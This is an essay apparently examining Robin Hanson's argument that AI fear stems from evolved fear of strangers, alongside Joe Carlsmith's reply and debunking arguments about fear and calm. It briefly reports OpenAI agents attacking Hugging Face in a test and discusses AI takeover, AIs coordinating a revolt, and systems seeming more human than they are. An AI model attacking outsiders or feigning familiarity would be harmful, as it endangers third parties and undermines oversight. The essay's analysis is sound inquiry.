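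Hanson's conclusion depends on his broad definition of genes, and a reader could accept that AI inherits human culture and still care more about children than about software. If an AI killed those children, it would be strange to say that their parents had favoured their descendants by building it. A deeper problem is that Hanson rejects one evolved tendency, wariness of strangers, on the grounds that selection favours helping descendants. If Street is right, what selection favours is no guide to what is good. Kahane says that anyone who blames an opponent's belief on a distorting influence should first rule out a similar influence on their own. Hanson replies to readers who do not care "what evolution wants" that few moral thinkers would defend raw fear of the other. That is true, but most people who worry about AI think it might do something terrible, so they are not defending raw fear.

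A reader who commented on *Defy Your Neck-Hairs* agreed that evolved instincts lead people to fear AI, but did not agree that the fear is mistaken. The reader pointed out that people also evolved defences against predators, parasites and hostile tribes, and that if advanced AI behaves like one of those, people will be right to treat it as an enemy. Whether the fear is mistaken therefore depends on how AI will behave.

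Hanson does have arguments about that, mostly from economics. He expects change to be gradual, with many companies competing to supply AI systems that customers like. He also expects these companies to test and monitor their systems closely, because they are liable for the damage the systems cause. He argues that incentives, more than kindness, keep people peaceful. Working adults could in theory kill all the retired people and take their property, but in his view they are deterred mainly by the threat of punishment and the fear of becoming the next target. He thinks similar incentives could restrain AI.

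The strength of these arguments does not depend on whether people fear strangers. Recent events count against some of them. Hanson expected the makers and users of AI systems to suffer most of the harm from their failures, but Hugging Face had no part in the test that led OpenAI's agents to attack it. He had suggested that liability law could cover failures that hurt outsiders. That might give companies a stronger incentive to test their systems, but it would not guarantee that the tests worked.

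### Carlsmith's reconstruction and reply

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has written the most careful reply to Hanson. Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, reconstructs the charge in three steps:

1. People who worry about AI fear future AIs more than future humans, because they think that AIs are more likely to commit murder, overthrow governments and violate property rights, and more likely to have values that would make the future worthless.
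2. AIs are not in fact more likely to do or value these things.
3. The additional fear of AI is therefore an arbitrary preference for one's own group.

As Carlsmith says, the argument depends almost entirely on its middle step. People are treating AI unfairly if that step is true, but responding to a real difference if it is false. He imagines a man called Bob who, unlike most people, likes to murder. If Bob becomes powerful, it is reasonable to protect one's babies and try to control him. Carlsmith points out that "not all fear is hatred", though he admits that people have a long history of mistaking harmless differences for dangerous ones.

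He also thinks some of Hanson's accusations don't apply to the people he accuses. Many of those most worried about AI would care about the welfare of an AI that could be happy or suffer, and they do not object to a mind because it is made of silicon. Everyone also treats some differences as important, or they could not explain why it is acceptable to own a laptop but not a slave.

Hanson argues for the middle step partly on the grounds that AI systems will resemble people, because companies will design them to fill roles people now fill. Carlsmith finds this under-argued, since a system could learn to do an accountant's job without learning to care about what accountants care about. He also doubts that laws and social pressure would still protect people if AIs held most of the physical power. Hanson's retired people are safe partly because the police are stronger than any gang that might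 rob them.

Hanson also argues that future humans will be less like us than we imagine. Values have changed enormously since ancient Greece, and he expects them to change much faster as economic growth speeds up. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he concludes that our descendants' values will conflict with ours even without AI, and asks whether it can matter so much that some descendants are made of metal. Carlsmith replies that if human values were going to drift until the future was worthless by our standards, that would be a reason to try harder to influence the future, not to relax about AI. But he is uneasy about that conclusion, because people who try to control the values of all later generations could do great harm. In a later essay in the same series, he calls parts of Hanson's critique implausible but credits him with "pointing at a real discomfort".

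A reader of Carlsmith's essay thought Carlsmith had overlooked another part of Hanson's charge, which is that people who "other" a group tend to assume its members will act together. Intelligent people could perhaps defeat everyone else if they joined forces, but they don't, because they have conflicting interests and don't see themselves as a side. AIs might not see themselves as a side either, and any AI that proposed a revolt would risk another AI reporting it. This is the most useful part of Hanson's complaint because it identifies a testable assumption. The Hugging Face attack provides a little evidence on both sides, since more than half of the agents joined in but the rest did not.

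### An octopus and a bear

Carlsmith thinks some worry about AI comes from something other than calculation. He opens his series on "otherness" and AI with the "second species" argument. Its premise is that artificial general intelligence would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans. Its conclusion is "That's scary." He calls the argument "very far from airtight logic" but likes it as a way to prompt people's intuitions. He sums it up as the advice that chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans.

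This argument starts with a powerful stranger and ends with a feeling, which leaves it open to an evolutionary explanation, but the example of chimpanzees also contains some evidence. Humans have destroyed much of the chimpanzees' forest without regarding them as enemies, and the chimpanzees could do nothing about it. This shows what can happen to a weaker species, and it does not depend on anyone's instincts. It does not show that AI would treat people in the same way. Carlsmith himself points out that people get to build the AI, whereas chimpanzees had no say in what humans would be like.

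He does not want fear to be the only response to a new kind of mind, and illustrates this with two documentaries. In *My Octopus Teacher*, Craig Foster, a burnt-out filmmaker, dives every day in a kelp forest off South Africa and gets to know an octopus. She is wary at first, but then she reaches out an arm and touches his hand, and later she rides on it and rests on his chest. In *Grizzly Man*, Timothy Treadwell spends thirteen summers among the bears of an Alaskan national park, filming and talking to them. He loved them and refused to put an electric fence around his camp. In 2003 a bear killed and ate him and his girlfriend.

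Carlsmith admires both men for approaching an animal with affection. But Foster was bigger and stronger than the octopus, so he risked little if he had misjudged her. Treadwell was at the mercy of the bears, and a bear didn't have to hate him to kill him. Werner Herzog, who directed *Grizzly Man*, looked at the bears' faces in Treadwell's footage and saw only indifference.

The comparison also suggests that strangeness is a poor guide to danger. An octopus is much less like a person than a bear is. It has eight arms and no bones, and its last common ancestor with humans lived more than 500 million years ago. Someone who trusted the more familiar animal would have chosen the bear. Hanson is therefore right that difference alone is a poor reason for fear, but it is also a mistake to trust something because it seems familiar. That matters for AI because companies train their systems to seem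 human. Carlsmith expects some future systems to be funny, gracious and socially skilled, and notes that they might have incentives to seem more like people than they are.

### Explaining calm

Debunking arguments also work against reassuring beliefs, and Hanson himself offers one in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*. Drawing on four decades among futurists and their audiences, he reports that most people are vaguely optimistic about the future until someone describes it to them in plausible detail, which makes them deeply uncomfortable. They usually stay calm because they simply believe that it is all science fiction and cannot really happen. If he is right, people's calm depends on how vividly they imagine the future, not on how safe it will be. Hanson thinks that such ignorance has been useful, because people who had foreseen past changes would have voted against many good ones. This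 is a reason to distrust people's reactions to change in general, but it is not evidence that the change AI brings will be safe.

Evolution explains other causes of calm at least as plausibly as it explains fear. Human ancestors depended on partners, and people today readily believe what strangers tell them and follow a robot through smoke. A chatbot that has been polite and useful a thousand times resembles a reliable partner. Suppose someone trusts 90% of safe systems and 80% of dangerous ones. If she initially thinks a system has a 10% chance of being dangerous, finding that she trusts it should lower her estimate only to about 9%.

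People also respond weakly to dangers that are slow or abstract. A graph of how quickly AI systems are improving is less likely to frighten people than a snarling dog, yet the graph could be the better warning. And people tend to be overconfident about what they control, as drivers are about accidents, so the engineers who build AI systems may underestimate the risk.

Someone whose salary or shares depend on selling AI also has a motive to believe that it is safe. But self-interest can explain alarm too. *The Psychology of AI Doom*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, suggests that some people give mild warnings about AI, are encouraged by attention and praise to become more alarmist, and then feel obliged to stay consistent with what they have said. The essay concedes that motives are hard to guess. The pressure to be consistent would also affect a scientist who had spent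 ten years telling audiences that such fears were silly. And if Amanda Gefter is right that frightening stories help to sell AI, the commercial motive could explain alarm as well.

People who have lost confidence in their instincts about AI have to examine the systems themselves to judge the risk. Debunking both fear and calm does not show that the truth lies halfway between them. If one gambler bets on red because of a dream and another bets on black because of a lucky shirt, the odds still depend on the wheel.

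### Which fears the explanation reaches

Kahane observes that debunking is most effective against beliefs supported only by intuition. Suppose a man is sure that robots will hate people, but his only reason is that he feels it. If an inherited suspicion of strangers explains his feeling, he should stop relying on it. The same is true if he got the idea from films, because screenwriters make robots hateful to improve the story, not because they have evidence about robots. A critic can therefore discredit his belief without knowing anything about human evolution.

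The expert arguments are different because they rely on instrumental convergence and do not assume malice. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, Hanson himself describes this worry as the fear that AI might become "murderously indifferent" and kill people when they get in its way. He attributes the worry to an inherited fear of strange and powerful rivals. That could explain why the conclusion frightens the experts, but not why they reached it by an argument in which the AI need not see anyone as a rival.

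Hanson could reply that people were frightened first and then looked for reasons. That may well have happened in some cases, but Kahane distinguishes bias that only leads a person to look for reasons from bias that also determines which reasons she accepts. If fear only made a researcher curious, it doesn't weaken her argument. Her confidence is suspect if fear also determined which arguments she found convincing, but other people, including those who feel no fear, can still check the argument.

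Inherited fear is more likely to affect how much weight experts give to an argument. Nobody can calculate the probability that a future AI will disempower humanity. Two researchers may agree on every step of the reasoning and still disagree on the probability, with one putting it at 5% and the other at 50%, because each has to judge how likely the steps are to hold for systems that do not yet exist. Temperament could explain much of that gap, and it could equally explain why a third researcher is confident that the probability is one in a million.

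Researchers could test how much of the worry about AI comes from fear. If Hanson is right that people fear AI because they fear change, those who worry about AI should also tend to oppose nuclear energy and genetic engineering, which he thinks the public has rejected out of fear. One reader of *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* objected that he and many of his friends generally welcome new technologies, but not AI. A survey could show whether he is typical. More directly, researchers could ask worried people which step of the argument they find most important, then show them good evidence against it. People who were persuaded by the argument should become less worried, while people who were frightened first will probably find another argument. Researchers could run the same test on calm people, using evidence against whatever reassures them.
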